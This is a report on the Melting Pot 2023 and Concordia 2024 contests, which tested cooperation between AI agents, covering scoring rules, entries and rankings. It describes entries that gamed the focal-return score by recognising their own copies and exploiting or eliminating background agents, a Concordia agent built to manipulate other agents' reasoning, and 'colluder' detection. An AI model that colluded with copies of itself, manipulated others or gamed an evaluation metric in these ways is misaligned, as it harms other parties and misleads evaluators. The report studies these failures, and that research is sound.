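# The Melting Pot and Concordia contests: testing cooperation between AI agents at NeurIPS 2023 and 2024

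## What the contests were for and how they test cooperation

The Melting Pot Contest of 2023 and the Concordia Contest of 2024 were public competitions to build AI agents that cooperate with partners they have never met. Both were part of NeurIPS, one of the largest annual machine learning conferences. The 2023 contest used small grid-world games from Melting Pot, a test suite by Google DeepMind researchers. Most entrants trained their agents by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. In the 2024 contest, the agents ran on a language model and acted in text-based worlds, which the organisers built with a software library called Concordia.

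The Cooperative AI Foundation organised both contests with researchers at Google DeepMind, MIT and other universities. The foundation is an English charity with a $15 million funding commitment from Macroscopic Ventures, and it supports research on how AI systems can cooperate with one another and with people. In its strategy for 2024, the foundation argued that AI systems that are safe on their own may still do harm when they interact, and that very little AI research deals with such interaction.

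The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Melting Pot Contest 2023*, which announced the first contest, lists three purposes: to advance the cooperative skill of AI agents in particular, ahead of their general skill; to build agreement among researchers on how to measure cooperation; and to widen the community working on the subject. The Foundation's emphasis had shifted somewhat by the second contest. Looking back in March 2025 in the Foundation's *Concordia Contest*, the organiser Chandler Smith called community-building the primary goal and put the study of agent designs second.

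The dates of both contests changed after they were first announced. The contest platform AIcrowd extended the 2023 submission deadline from 15 to 18 November. For 2024, CBMM's *The Concordia Contest at NeurIPS 2024* (2024), a notice from an MIT research centre, gave a start date of 10 September, while the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Concordia Contest 2024* gives 18 September. The table gives the final dates.

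| | Melting Pot Contest | Concordia Contest |
|---|---|---|
| Development and submissions | 31 August to 18 November 2023 | 18 September to 31 October 2024 |
| Final evaluation | 22 to 28 November 2023 | from 1 November 2024 |
| Event at NeurIPS | 15 December 2023 | 15 December 2024 |
| Organisers | Cooperative AI Foundation, Google DeepMind, MIT | the same three, with UC Berkeley and University College London |
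| Hosting platform | AIcrowd | Codabench |
| Prizes | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Computing support | up to $50,000 on offer | $50,000 on offer, $33,000 received |
| Participants | over 600, in more than 100 teams | 197 |
| Teams in the final evaluation | 23 | 25 |

The first contest drew three times as many people as the second, but only 23 of the 73 teams that submitted an agent during development went on to the final evaluation. AIcrowd's *MeltingPot Challenge 2023 Official Rules* also required teams to publish their code under an open-source licence to collect a prize.

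### Cooperation when interests partly conflict

Traffic is an everyday example of the problem. Each driver can save a few seconds by entering a junction before it has cleared, but if enough drivers do so, the junction jams and they all arrive later than if everyone had waited. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) used congestion among self-driving cars to make the same point in *Melting Pot*, a short introduction to the test suite.

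Researchers call this kind of situation mixed-motive. All the parties can gain from cooperating, but their interests partly conflict, so each may be tempted not to. Chess is not mixed-motive, because one player's gain is the other's loss. Nor is a game in which a whole team shares one score, because the players' interests are the same. In *Melting Pot Contest*, the organisers' report on the first competition, Trivedi, Khan and colleagues (2024) count both social dilemmas and bargaining problems as mixed-motive. Social dilemmas include overfishing and leaving others to pay for a public good. In a bargaining problem, several agreements would each be better for everyone than no agreement, but the parties disagree over which to adopt and may end up with none.

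The organisers call what an agent needs in such situations "cooperative intelligence". Their informal working definition adapts one that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter gave in 2007: "intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Trivedi and colleagues added that the agent must also succeed with a wide range of other agents, and that it must reach its goals in ways that also promote social welfare. For simplicity, they defined social welfare as the plain sum of what all the players earn, but noted that other measures exist, such as the Rawlsian one, which is based on how the worst-off player fares.

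In their report on the second contest, *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) also start from Legg and Hutter, but they refer to goals that represent mutual gains. This is a stricter condition than a higher sum, because the sum can rise while one of the parties loses.

Skill at cooperating is hard to separate from skills that serve harmful ends. The organisers' main example is commitment. An agent that can bind itself to keep a promise makes possible agreements that would otherwise be too risky, but it can also bind itself to carry out a threat. The Cooperative AI Foundation makes a similar point about understanding other agents, which helps in both finding compromises and deceiving people. It therefore aims for what it calls differential progress, meaning faster progress on abilities that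 raise social welfare than on abilities that are equally useful for harm. Trivedi and colleagues adopt this aim for the contest only "to the extent that this is possible". The Foundation has also funded a project to measure coercive capabilities directly, led by Sophia Hatz, a peace and conflict researcher at Uppsala University.

### The test, step by step

Both contests took their test protocol from two papers on the Melting Pot suite. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) pointed out that researchers test image classifiers on pictures the classifiers have not seen, but had no comparable practice for groups of interacting agents. This was a problem because agents that only ever meet each other can become fitted to each other's quirks. Adding tests was also slow, since building one more test environment is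 about as much work as designing a computer game.

For any one agent, the behaviour of the others is part of the environment, so researchers can create a new test by changing the other players, without building a new world. Leibo and colleagues (2021) expressed this as "Substrate + Background Population = Scenario" and used it to produce more than 80 scenarios. In *Melting Pot 2.0*, Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022) expanded the suite to over 50 game worlds and over 250 scenarios, and added games in which the players have different roles.

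A test begins with a substrate, a game world and its rules without the players. In Melting Pot, each player sees only part of this world and receives its own reward. Contestants in 2023 had the substrates from the start and could train in them by any method for as long as they liked.

The organisers then add background agents. For Melting Pot, these are mostly bots that the designers trained to behave in particular ways, such as cleaning a shared river only while others are cleaning it. Training these bots is easier than the contestants' task, because the designers can directly reward the behaviour they want, using information about the game that a contestant's agent never receives. The designers then watch each candidate play 10 to 30 rounds with other bots and reject those that do not behave as intended. For Concordia, the designers modelled the background agents on familiar human types,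 such as the naive altruist, the stubborn character and the person who cooperates as long as others do.

A scenario consists of a substrate, a particular set of background agents and a number of open places. The contestant's agents, known as focal agents, fill the open places. In Melting Pot, a contestant submits a whole population of agents for each substrate, and the test draws an agent from it independently for each place. A team therefore cannot assign one agent to clean and another to harvest, and any division of labour has to arise during play.

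A scenario is in resident mode when focal agents are the majority and in visitor mode when they are the minority. Leibo and colleagues explain the need for both with the example of a maker of self-driving cars, who cannot know whether the cars will be rare on the roads or will soon outnumber all others, and so needs them to work in either case.

The contests need both modes because each reveals failures that the other can miss. An agent that takes more than its share of a common resource may do well as a lone visitor and cause little damage. The resulting collapse appears only in resident mode, where many copies of the agent share the same world. A population that has settled on a private convention, such as always giving way to the left, will run smoothly in resident mode, and only visitor mode will show that its members cannot adapt to a society that gives way to the right. Resident mode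 also tests whether cooperation among the focal agents survives the arrival of a few strangers who may exploit it. Smith and colleagues connect this to evolutionary game theory, where a pattern of behaviour counts as robust if a small number of deviants cannot take over a population that follows it.

Finally, the scenarios that decide the ranking are held out, so contestants cannot see them while building their agents. For 2023 the organisers published 22 scenarios for development and held out 51 others for the final test. However, during a ten-day practice phase, teams received their scores on 12 of the 51 and could adjust their agents in response, though they never saw the background agents' code. The 2024 contest used 14 held-out scenarios.

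Melting Pot's held-out scenarios place the focal agents with unfamiliar players. The agents know the map and the rules from training, so a poor result points to trouble with the players rather than the place. Agapiou and colleagues chose this deliberately, because most earlier work on generalisation in reinforcement learning had varied the physical surroundings and left out the social ones. An agent that cooperates well with strangers in a known game may still do badly in a game it has never played. Concordia kept the same five basic situations for development and final evaluation, but the organisers varied the time, the place and the number of players as well as the partners, so a low score there is harder to trace to one cause.

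### Focal return

The 2023 contest ranked its entries by focal return, the average reward earned by each focal agent. Take a scenario with n players, m of them focal. Let Rᵢ be the total reward that player i can expect, and let cᵢ be 1 if player i is a focal agent and 0 if it is a background agent. Then:

focal return = (c₁R₁ + c₂R₂ + … + cₙRₙ) / m

social welfare = R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ

The cᵢ remove the background agents from the first sum, while the second sum includes all agents. Because rewards differ widely in scale between games, AIcrowd rescaled each result so that 0 matched the worst baseline agent from the 2022 paper and 1 matched the best. It then averaged the results within each substrate and across the contest's four substrates.

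Focal return can rise while social welfare falls, as an invented example shows. Two focal agents and one background agent share a piece of land, and each earns 50. Focal return is (50 + 50) / 2 = 50, and social welfare is 150. If the focal agents instead eliminate the third player at the start and divide the land, they earn 60 each and the third player earns nothing. Focal return rises to 60, and social welfare falls to 120.

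| | Focal agents earn | Background agent earns | Focal return | Social welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three share | 50 and 50 | 50 | 50 | 150 |
| Focal agents eliminate the third | 60 and 60 | 0 | 60 | 120 |

Focal return has risen by a fifth, while social welfare has fallen by a fifth. A ranking by focal return puts the second pair of agents ahead, although the first pair is more cooperative by the organisers' own definition. The case is plausible, since Trivedi and colleagues found two focal agents doing much the same thing in a video from the contest.

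Agapiou and colleagues left the background agents' rewards out of the score because they wanted one measure that would work across the entire suite. The suite includes purely competitive games, where total reward is useless as a measure because all players' rewards always add up to zero. This is a weak reason for leaving them out of the contest's score, since its four substrates were all mixed-motive. Both Melting Pot papers also proposed secondary measures, including the average return of the background agents, as a hint of how trained agents might affect people, but the 2023 ranking did not use these measures.

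The choice of scenarios was supposed to tie focal return to cooperation. According to the Foundation's announcement, agents in these settings "must engage in cooperative behaviour" to earn a high return. Trivedi and colleagues state a weaker condition in their report, that it had to be possible for an agent to reach its goals while promoting social welfare. The invented example meets the weaker condition, since the agents could have shared and done reasonably well, but nothing in it makes sharing the way to earn the highest return. Smith and colleagues wrote the stronger condition into the protocol for the second contest, where a focal agent is meant to do well if and only if it takes up opportunities for mutual gain. They also defined the score by the proportion of players who end up cooperating, instead of by the focal agents' earnings alone.

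## The Melting Pot Contest of 2023: games, winning entries and what their scores measured

Whether agents had to cooperate to earn a high focal return in 2023 depended on the games and the other players. Trivedi and colleagues chose four games from the Melting Pot suite that they considered solvable and that called for different kinds of cooperation. Qin, Deng and Deng (2024) give the rules of each game in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Toward Mixed-Motivation Collaboration*, a paper about their own entry.

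In Clean Up, seven players earn rewards by eating apples in an orchard. Pollution builds up in a nearby river, and the dirtier the river, the more slowly the apples grow. So somebody has to leave the orchard to clean the river, which earns no reward, while the others eat.

Allelopathic Harvest has sixteen players and berries of three colours. Each colour ripens faster as its share of the field grows, so everyone gains if the players settle on one colour, but they prefer different colours.

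In Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix, eight players roam an arena and collect resources that stand for either cooperation or defection. When two players interact, their rewards depend on what each is carrying. Two pure cooperators receive 3 each, and two pure defectors receive 1 each. If a pure defector meets a pure cooperator, the defector receives 5 and the cooperator receives 0.

Territory: Rooms gives each of nine players a room. Players claim walls by touching them or by firing a "claiming beam", and claimed walls produce rewards at random. A "zapping beam" destroys walls and removes other players from the game for good, which frees their walls for others to claim.

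The designers built the background agents using what they call the puppet method. They first trained a neural network to pursue any of several simple goals, switching the goal at random intervals. During play, a short script then set the goal according to what was happening in the game. These scripts allowed quite specific behavior. For example, some bots in the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperate until other players have defected on them once, twice or three times, and then defect for the rest of the game.

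### Phases and scores

The contest had three phases. The table counts a team as above the baseline if its rescaled score exceeded 1.

| Phase | Teams | Scenarios | Episodes per scenario | Teams above the best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 73 | 22 public | 4 | 8 |
| Practice, with feedback on scores | 23 | 12 of the 51 held-out | 20 | 8 |
| Final evaluation | 23 | all 51 held-out | 80 | 8 |

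For the final evaluation, each team picked up to three of its earlier submissions, and the best one counted. Eight weaker submissions ran for only 20 episodes, according to a later reanalysis. The organisers found very little overlap between the leading teams' 95% confidence intervals. When they discarded the best and worst quarters of the runs, the gaps narrowed but the order stayed the same. The ranking is therefore unlikely to be due to chance.

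The team Marlshmallows won first place and $5,000 with hand-written rules for each game, without any training. Qin and colleagues, who competed as team rookie, report that they came second. Third place is less certain. Tess-v1 comes after these two in the *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report*, but the speaking order at the NeurIPS session was different, and neither order is a ranking.

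### Hand-written rules

Since no team could assign roles in advance, Marlshmallows' agents chose theirs during play. In Clean Up, they all walked to the west wall and stood side by side. At timestep 35, the two nearest the water became cleaners and the others became harvesters, which only ate apples from then on. Any agent that did not reach the wall in time became an extra cleaner.

A cleaner left to eat if it had seen no dirt for 20 timesteps, or if it had seen enough other players in the water during that time (two for the first cleaner, three for the second). A cleaner that had left went back to the river after three timesteps in the grass without an apple in view. This is a workable division of labour, and it also takes advantage of helpful strangers. When both of the team's cleaners were in the water, the first could leave as soon as one stranger joined them.

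In Territory, the agents needed to identify their teammates. Each began with a fixed routine of turning and firing its claiming beam, and treated any neighbour that did not do the same as a background player. But an agent could usually see only four of the other eight players at the start, so the team added a greeting in which two players each fired their claiming beam when they first came into view of each other. Since each agent had only eight others to greet, any player that fired the beam more than eight times had to be a background player.

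The agents then claimed every free or stranger-owned wall they could reach. At timestep 70, or earlier if a stranger came in, they began breaking through walls into other areas. They stayed out of the strangers' line of fire, attacked during the delay after a stranger fired, and retreated when injured.

Marlshmallows, the contest's winner, used much simpler rules for the Prisoner's Dilemma, the best known of the four games. Its agents collected red resources, which stand for defection, whenever they could see any, and green ones otherwise.

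Team monkey_king also wrote rules for each game, and its agents lined up in Clean Up to count their teammates before dividing the work. With four or more, one cleaned, one cleaned when necessary and the rest ate. In other games its rules were less aggressive. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, its agents sought cooperation and defected only after others had defected repeatedly. In Territory, they painted their own rooms and then stood guard until timestep 100, attacking only intruders and retaliating against players who repainted their walls. After that they took unclaimed walls next door, and from timestep 200 they invaded the room above if most of its walls were unclaimed.

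### Learning entries

Tess-v1 relied on reward shaping, or training agents on extra rewards that the game does not give. In Clean Up, the team rewarded cleaning as well as eating, but it rewarded cleaners only when somebody ate an apple, based on what the cleaners had done in the previous ten timesteps. Agents could therefore learn where cleaning helped, instead of cleaning as often as possible. In Allelopathic Harvest, the team rewarded agents for shooting players who planted any colour but red. When the agents came to value shooting too highly, the team halved the reward and continued training.

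MeltingTeam had each agent draw a prosocial or antisocial persona at the start of each training episode. A prosocial agent's reward rose with the population's average reward, while an antisocial agent's fell with it. This exposed the agents to more varied co-players than playing against identical copies would have.

For Territory, the team trained its agents in stages. A single agent first learned to break walls and claim resources while the other players stood idle. Two copies of it then learned together, with rewards for shooting and penalties for being shot. A third stage with three or four learners improved them only slightly.

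Team rookie used a value decomposition network, a method designed for teams that share one reward. It added up the agents' individual rewards and trained the network to estimate the total future reward as a sum:

Q_total = Q₁ + Q₂ + … + Qₙ

Each Qᵢ depends only on what agent i has seen and done, so each agent can act alone by choosing the action with the highest Qᵢ. Cleaning the river earns the cleaner nothing directly, but it can have a high value in training because it raises the total. Rookie also added a selfish bot to its training games and reports ranking first in Clean Up.

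In Allelopathic Harvest, the team rookie planned for its agents to recognise each other by turning blue, an unpopular colour, once the berries were all one colour. However, the team had mixed up the codes for red and blue, and noticed only on the last day of the contest. It did badly in that game but still finished second overall.

Recognising teammates was not confined to hand-written entries. Rookie also used a recognition routine in Territory, where its agents first coloured only the middle of each wall and then encroached on players who had behaved differently. MeltingTeam believed that the ideal strategy in the Prisoner's Dilemma was to cooperate with its own agents and defect against everyone else. It trained its agents to cooperate with everybody only because it could not tell from the images which players were its own. So four of the five teams in the appendix either built some means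 of recognition or wanted one. Teams had an incentive to favour their own agents because focal return counts only what those agents earn.

### High scores without cooperation

Trivedi and colleagues compared what focal and background agents had earned and found that background agents often did poorly alongside high-scoring teams. The problem was worse with hand-written rules than with trained agents. In the video mentioned earlier, from Territory, two focal agents kill the only background agent and then share the territory.

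The organisers also describe a milder case from Clean Up, in a scenario where the background agents start cleaning once a focal agent does. The focal agents line up to identify each other, and one of them cleans until the background agents join in. All the focal agents then eat while the background agents clean. The organisers do not regard this as necessarily antisocial, since the river does get cleaned.

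The public scenarios help to explain such behaviour. In Territory, two of the four public scenarios placed the focal agents with aggressors, and the other two placed them with bots that did nothing. Entries developed on these scenarios never met a stranger they could cooperate with. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, some scenarios contained bots that always cooperated, against which defecting earns 5 and cooperating earns 3. Others penalised selfishness, such as those with bots that retaliate forever after one defection. Only some of the scenarios therefore matched the statement in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Contest* that agents would have to cooperate to earn a high return.

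The top two teams excelled in some games and did very badly in others. The organisers attributed this to overfitting, or tuning an entry too closely to particular games. For rookie, the colour mix-up is a simpler explanation of at least one bad result. Marlshmallows' weak game was the Prisoner's Dilemma, where its preference for defection probably lowered its score considerably. Two of its own agents carrying only red earned 1 each when they met, instead of 3. Both teams could still finish at the top because the final score was an average over four games and had no upper limit, so a very high score in one game could make up for a poor one in another.

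The organisers drew three lessons. The first concerns hand-written entries, which were tailored more closely to focal return than trained ones were. The organisers had assumed that trained agents would not exploit the difference between focal and background players. They had not planned for people writing the exploit by hand, although AIcrowd's rules let entrants design agents however they liked. Banning hand-written entries would not have been enough, because rookie combined a trained network with hand-written recognition routines.

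The second lesson is that ranking teams on their scores in each game would have stopped them from winning by scoring well in only a few. The organisers added that the final scenarios may have resembled the public ones more than they had anticipated, and recommended more varied scenarios. They had intended some resemblance, since they generated both sets from the same distribution.

Their third lesson is to use several measures of social welfare. The Territory video shows why one alternative measure, the sum of all rewards, might not be enough. After the killing, the survivors can claim the victim's walls, so the sum may hardly fall. A measure based on the worst-off player would fully reflect the harm.

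### Measuring abilities separately

To learn more than the average scores could show, the organisers labelled the held-out scenarios with 16 tags for what each required of an agent, such as reciprocity or forgiveness. They then used a measurement layout, a Bayesian model that estimates an agent's separate abilities from its scores and these labels. Their first version covered eight entries and used only four of the tags, along with the four games. By its estimates, Marlshmallows' entry was among the worst at the Prisoner's Dilemma but very good at visiting unfamiliar groups. One low-scoring entry was the best of the eight at Allelopathic Harvest.

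In *Beyond the high score* (September 2025), Tešić, Zhao and colleagues applied a revised layout to 26 submissions, this time concentrating on cooperative abilities. They first cut the 16 labels to seven. Partner choice, time pressure and ostracism applied to exactly the same scenarios as one another, so they kept only time pressure. Teaching and sanctioning also overlapped exactly, so they kept only teaching. They then dropped every label associated with higher scores, reasoning that a real demand should make a scenario harder. The remaining labels were visiting, dealing with newcomers, time pressure, convention following, teaching, forgiveness and reciprocity.

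For each submission, the model estimates seven abilities, θ₁ to θ₇, and one "base chance", ρ, all between 0 and 1. The expected score in a scenario is a product of seven factors:

expected score = λ₁ × λ₂ × … × λ₇

where λⱼ = θⱼ if the scenario demands ability j, and λⱼ = ρ if it does not.

Because the factors multiply, strength in one ability cannot make up for the lack of another. For an agent with a base chance of 0.9, all seven factors are 0.9 in a scenario with no demands, and the expected score is 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48. If the scenario demands reciprocity and the agent's reciprocity is 0.4, the expected score falls to 0.9⁶ × 0.4 ≈ 0.21. Without demands, the expected score is the base chance raised to the seventh power, so small differences in the base chance compound.

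Tešić and colleagues found that higher-scoring entries had higher base chances, while some lower-scoring entries were better at reciprocity and convention following. The table compares their estimates for the winner's best submission with those for a lower-scoring one from team 5.

| | Winner's best submission | Submission from team 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Base chance | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Visiting | 0.97 | 0.68 |
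| Reciprocity | 0.42 | 0.63 |
| Convention following | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Dealing with newcomers | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| Time pressure | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| Teaching | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Forgiveness | 0.80 | 0.73 |

With these estimates, the formula gives the winner an expected score of 0.29 in a scenario without demands, compared with 0.22 for the other submission. In a scenario that demands only reciprocity, the winner's expected score is lower than the other submission's, at 0.14 compared with 0.18. Tešić and colleagues consider it plausible that the leading entries gained much of their lead where cooperation brought no advantage. Several trained entries had base chances as high as the hand-written winner's, which is another reason to doubt that hand-written code was the whole problem.

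The analysis only partly supports this conclusion. "No demand" means that none of the seven remaining labels applies, and the researchers dropped the label for resident mode. An entry could therefore have earned a high base chance because its agents cooperated well with each other as residents. The researchers also selected the labels by their correlation with the scores of the 18 stronger submissions, which may make strong entries look worse on the labels they kept.

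Some labels apply to only a few scenarios, so the estimates are imprecise. The winner's teaching ability, for example, could be anywhere from 0.61 to 0.93. The labels predicted scores poorly for several entries, and for two weak ones the model was no more accurate than using the entry's average score. The model also doesn't account for which game a scenario belongs to. If many of the reciprocity scenarios came from the Prisoner's Dilemma, the winner's low reciprocity may only reflect its bad results in that game.

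All five researchers also co-wrote the contest report, so this is not an independent check, though they had little to gain from finding fault with their own contest. The finding about base chances also fits the low returns of background agents, which the organisers had measured without using any of these labels.

In 2024, the organisers called Melting Pot "an unsolved problem", with room for improvement in the vast majority of scenarios. Two later papers, *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) and *Metric-Gradient Projection for Stable Multi-Agent Policy Learning* (2026), report gains over rival training methods on games from the suite, including Clean Up. Neither gives new results on the contest's 51 held-out scenarios, so they don't show that the problem has been solved.

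## The Concordia Contest of 2024: design, entries and final ranking

In the second contest, agents wrote what they wanted to do in plain English instead of choosing from fixed moves in a grid world. Another agent, called the Game Master, which also ran on a language model, decided what happened as a result.

### How a Concordia world runs

Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues borrowed this arrangement from tabletop role-playing games such as Dungeons & Dragons (*Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space*, 2023). In these games, one player, the Game Master, describes the world and decides what happens when the other players try to act in it.

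In Concordia, the Game Master sends an agent an observation, a few lines of text about what its character can see and hear. The agent replies with what its character tries to do, such as "Alex makes breakfast". The Game Master then checks whether the action is possible, settles any conflict with what other characters are trying to do, and writes what happened. It also moves the clock forward and sends out new observations.

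Experimenters can have the Game Master track quantities such as each character's money. A character who tries to spend more than it has then learns that the action was invalid. Experimenters can also divide a simulation into scenes. *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (2026) describes psychology experiments simulated in Concordia, in which each scene has a set place, supporting characters and any planned events.

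Smith and colleagues print part of a haggling exchange from the contest. Maeve Parsnipvale, a character run by the entry shuqing_bossy, is selling apples to Linnea. Maeve admits the apples are "a bit bruised" but suggests they would make a delicious pie. She says she paid two coins each for them and would sell them for one and a half. Linnea evidently offers one coin, because Maeve calls that a bit low and proposes one and a quarter. The two then reach a deal.

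In Concordia, each of Maeve's lines is an action. The Game Master passes it to Linnea as an observation, Linnea responds, and the bargaining continues until they agree or run out of rounds. A reward model, also based on a language model, then scores the outcome for each agent using criteria specific to that world.

The dialogue doesn't make clear whether Maeve did well. If she really paid two coins, she loses money at every price she proposes, and the sale helps her only if nobody else would have paid more for bruised apples. But she may have been bluffing about the cost. A language model's summary of the exchange, written for the organisers, praised her patience and her "pragmatic agreement", but neither would have earned her anything if the price was bad.

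### The five worlds

The contest used five substrates, each built around a familiar social problem.

Haggling takes place in Fruitville, where two to four merchants bargain over the price of fruit. A sale can benefit both buyer and seller, but each gains more from a better price, and a merchant who pushes too hard may lose the deal. In another exchange from the contest, a merchant called Ivy Mossheart stays polite, praises the fruit and makes small counteroffers, but fails to get a deal.

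In Reality Show, contestants on a television programme play a series of small games and can talk before each decision. One is the Prisoner's Dilemma, as in the 2023 contest. In another, Chicken, a player does best by holding firm while the other gives way, but if both hold firm, both get the worst result. In the third, the Stag Hunt, everyone does best by hunting together, but a player who joins the hunt alone gets nothing, so a cautious player may settle for a smaller prize that needs no partner. Promises and reputations matter because the same contestants meet repeatedly.

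Pub Coordination has the mildest conflict of the five. Friends want to spend the evening together but prefer different pubs. Pubs also close unexpectedly, and not everyone knows, so the friends have to share information as well as compromise.

Labor Collective Action is closer to Clean Up, the polluted river game, because some players have to give something up for a benefit that everyone receives. Workers decide each day whether to strike or go to work. If enough of them strike, the boss comes under pressure to raise everyone's wages, but workers who stay on the job keep earning in the meantime. A labour organiser tries to keep the strike going, while the boss can cut wages.

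In State Formation, raiders threaten two villages, and the village elders negotiate an alliance. Each elder also has to win over influential people in their own village, and both villages must then contribute what they promised. In one run, an elder named Ella asks a fellow villager to support the alliance and argues that joint patrols should come before cultural exchange.

Most of the background agents were open to cooperation, but the organisers added players to some of the final scenarios who offered no real opportunity to cooperate. This was to test whether entries could detect such players and avoid being exploited. An agent that agreed to everything would therefore do badly in some scenarios.

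### One model for every team

Contestants did not choose the language model that their agents ran on. They submitted only a scaffold, the code around the model. Smith and colleagues write an agent's behaviour as:

action = LLM(f(o))

Here o is the observation from the Game Master and f is the scaffold, which turns the observation into the text the model receives. A scaffold can also store memories, do arithmetic, rule out actions and call the model several times before producing an answer.

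Vezhnevets and colleagues offer a simple example, based on work by the organisation theorists James March and Johan Olsen. The scaffold has the model answer three questions in turn: what kind of situation this is, what kind of person the character is, and what such a person would do in such a situation. The answers depend on the character's past, but a full life story would not fit into the model's input, so the scaffold searches the character's memories and passes on only the relevant ones. The organisers gave contestants an online notebook built around these three questions, so that people with little programming experience could also design an agent.

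Every entry ran on Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model with nine billion parameters. The organisers had compared it with Llama and Mistral models and found that it performed best for its cost. Teams could not win by paying for a stronger model, so differences between entries had to come from the scaffolds. The organisers also capped the number of model calls an agent could make at each step and the length of its inputs and outputs, and banned outside services and databases. These rules kept evaluation costs predictable and prevented teams from gaining an advantage by making many more calls.

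Some inequalities remained despite the rules. In a survey after the contest, 14 of 20 teams said limited computing resources had held them back, for instance in testing their agents. Participants also complained that the organisers had changed the evaluation model partway through, which made earlier results a poor guide to later ones.

### The veil of ignorance

The organisers described the contest as taking place behind a "veil of ignorance". The phrase comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who asked what principles of justice people would choose if they did not know their place in society. Contestants had to design an agent without knowing what identity or setting it would be given, or whom it would meet.

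Each team submitted one agent for all five worlds, whereas entrants in 2023 could build a separate population for each game. The organisers gave every copy of the agent its own memories, personality and social position, so the same agent might have to play a fruit seller in one scenario and a striking worker in another. Teams could not write rules for a particular character, or for a particular spot on the map as Marlshmallows had done in 2023.

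Contestants knew more than the word "veil" suggests, because they had already seen the five basic situations in the development phase. During that phase they could submit an agent once a day and see its score. They made 878 submission attempts in all.

### What the contest scored

The protocol's score is the share of players who end up cooperating. The designers decide in advance which choices count as cooperative, such as striking in Labor Collective Action. Scoring therefore doesn't require comparing how much different people benefit from an outcome, which is a long-standing problem in welfare economics.

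The contest scored agents on their individual returns, on the premise that they had to cooperate to do well. The organisers acknowledged that agents could gain in the short term by defecting, but said that defection typically lowered both social welfare and the defector's own result.

A hypothetical strike shows how the two scores can diverge. Suppose four of five workers are striking, and four are enough to win a raise. If the fifth joins them, the share of cooperators rises from 80% to 100%, so the protocol favours striking. But if the fifth keeps working, it earns its daily wage and still gets the raise, so a score based on individual returns favours working. The two scores agree only if the strike would fail without the fifth worker, or if the others find a way to punish strike-breaking. Individual returns therefore measured cooperation well only to the extent that the designers had prevented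 agents from gaining by free-riding in each scenario.

### The entries

Taehun Cha, a PhD candidate at Korea University, built the winning agent, taehun_cgcal, alone. According to *Taehun Cha Wins the First Place from Concordia Contest @ Neurips 2024*, a notice from his research group, the agent weighed the reward it expected from an action against the common ground between the agents. In the haggling example, a seller built this way would look for a price that both sides could accept while tracking its own profit.

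Avinaash Anand Kulandaivel, an independent participant, came second with fluffyagent_v16. His agent first built a structured description of the world and the other agents from its limited observations. It then prompted the model to act as a trusted adviser, reasoning about the situation with ideas from game theory and allowing for the others' limited rationality. It used both the description and the advice to choose an action.

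Hyeonggeun Yun's entry, which took third place, drew on loss aversion, people's tendency to mind a loss more than they value an equal gain. It gave each possible action a loss score from 0 to 10 and chose the action with the smallest expected loss.

Caution was common among the strongest entries. Sneheel Sarangi and Chetan Talele's super_agent reasoned about the other characters' states of mind but kept to a fixed risk-averse strategy, which it adapted to each scenario. The larg_best_option_agent, which narrowly missed the final, chose whichever action reduced risk while still serving its current goals. Caution makes sense when a failed negotiation leaves everyone with nothing, but the contest did not test it separately from the rest of each design.

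The three-person team behind MegaMind observed that no single strategy suits every interaction. Their agent picked one of several "expert" personalities, based on what had happened so far, to counter the other players. The word "counter" suggests that the team saw the other players as opponents. The designer of peace_agent explicitly called the contest "a zero-sum competitive environment". That agent repeated other agents' stated actions back to them in altered form to manipulate their reasoning.

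At least two teams tried to have their agents recognise copies of themselves, as several teams had done in 2023. Secret AIgent included a clone detector to help identical agents cooperate. Sherlock looked for other Sherlock agents, which its designers called "colluders", and had separate strategies for scenarios with and without them. Neither did well in the first stage, where Secret AIgent came 20th and Sherlock 23rd, both below the organisers' ready-made agent, rational_agent. Recognition may have been harder in 2024 because a Concordia agent had to pick out its copies from the conversation of characters with different personalities, whereas a Melting Pot agent could fire a beam in an agreed pattern.

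More elaborate scaffolds did not reliably help either. J7_se7en, which led the model through layers of questions about its emotions, its social standing, group dynamics and risk, came last. In the survey, teams that had tried other core ideas before settling on one finished 10th on average, compared with 22nd for teams that had not. Experimenting may have helped, but teams with more time or skill were probably also more likely to experiment.

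### Two stages and a reversal

The organisers had announced that they would rank entries by average returns. However, the randomised settings made raw scores hard to compare between scenarios, so they used Elo ratings, a system devised for chess. Elo ignores the size of a score and considers only who did better in each pairwise comparison. The difference between two ratings gives the expected chance that one agent will beat the other:

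chance that i beats j = 1 / (1 + 10^((rⱼ − rᵢ) / 400))

In the first stage, the organisers rated all 25 entries and the rational-agent baseline on the held-out scenarios. The five highest-rated entries then played one another in a cross-play round. Because the baseline also took part in this round, Smith and colleagues refer to a "top five" in some places and a "top six" in others.

| Agent | First-stage Elo (place) | Cross-play Elo (place) | Elo over both stages | Cross-play place by voting rules |
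|---|---|---|---|---|
| taehun_cgcal | 1564 (4th) | 1561 (1st) | 1546 | 1st |
| fluffyagent_v16 | 1577 (2nd) | 1538 (2nd) | 1526 | 2nd |
| Yun's loss-aversion agent | 1562 (5th) | 1533 (3rd) | 1524 | 3rd |
| super_agent | 1566 (3rd) | 1476 (4th) | 1486 | 5th |
| rational-agent baseline | 1477 (16th) | 1459 (5th) | 1443 | 6th |
| MegaMind | 1588 (1st) | 1433 (6th) | 1475 | 4th |

MegaMind led the first stage but came last in cross-play, below the baseline. The winner's rating hardly changed, going from 1564 among all the entries to 1561 among the finalists. The second rating is the stronger result, because Elo measures standing only within a group and the average was 1500 in both stages.

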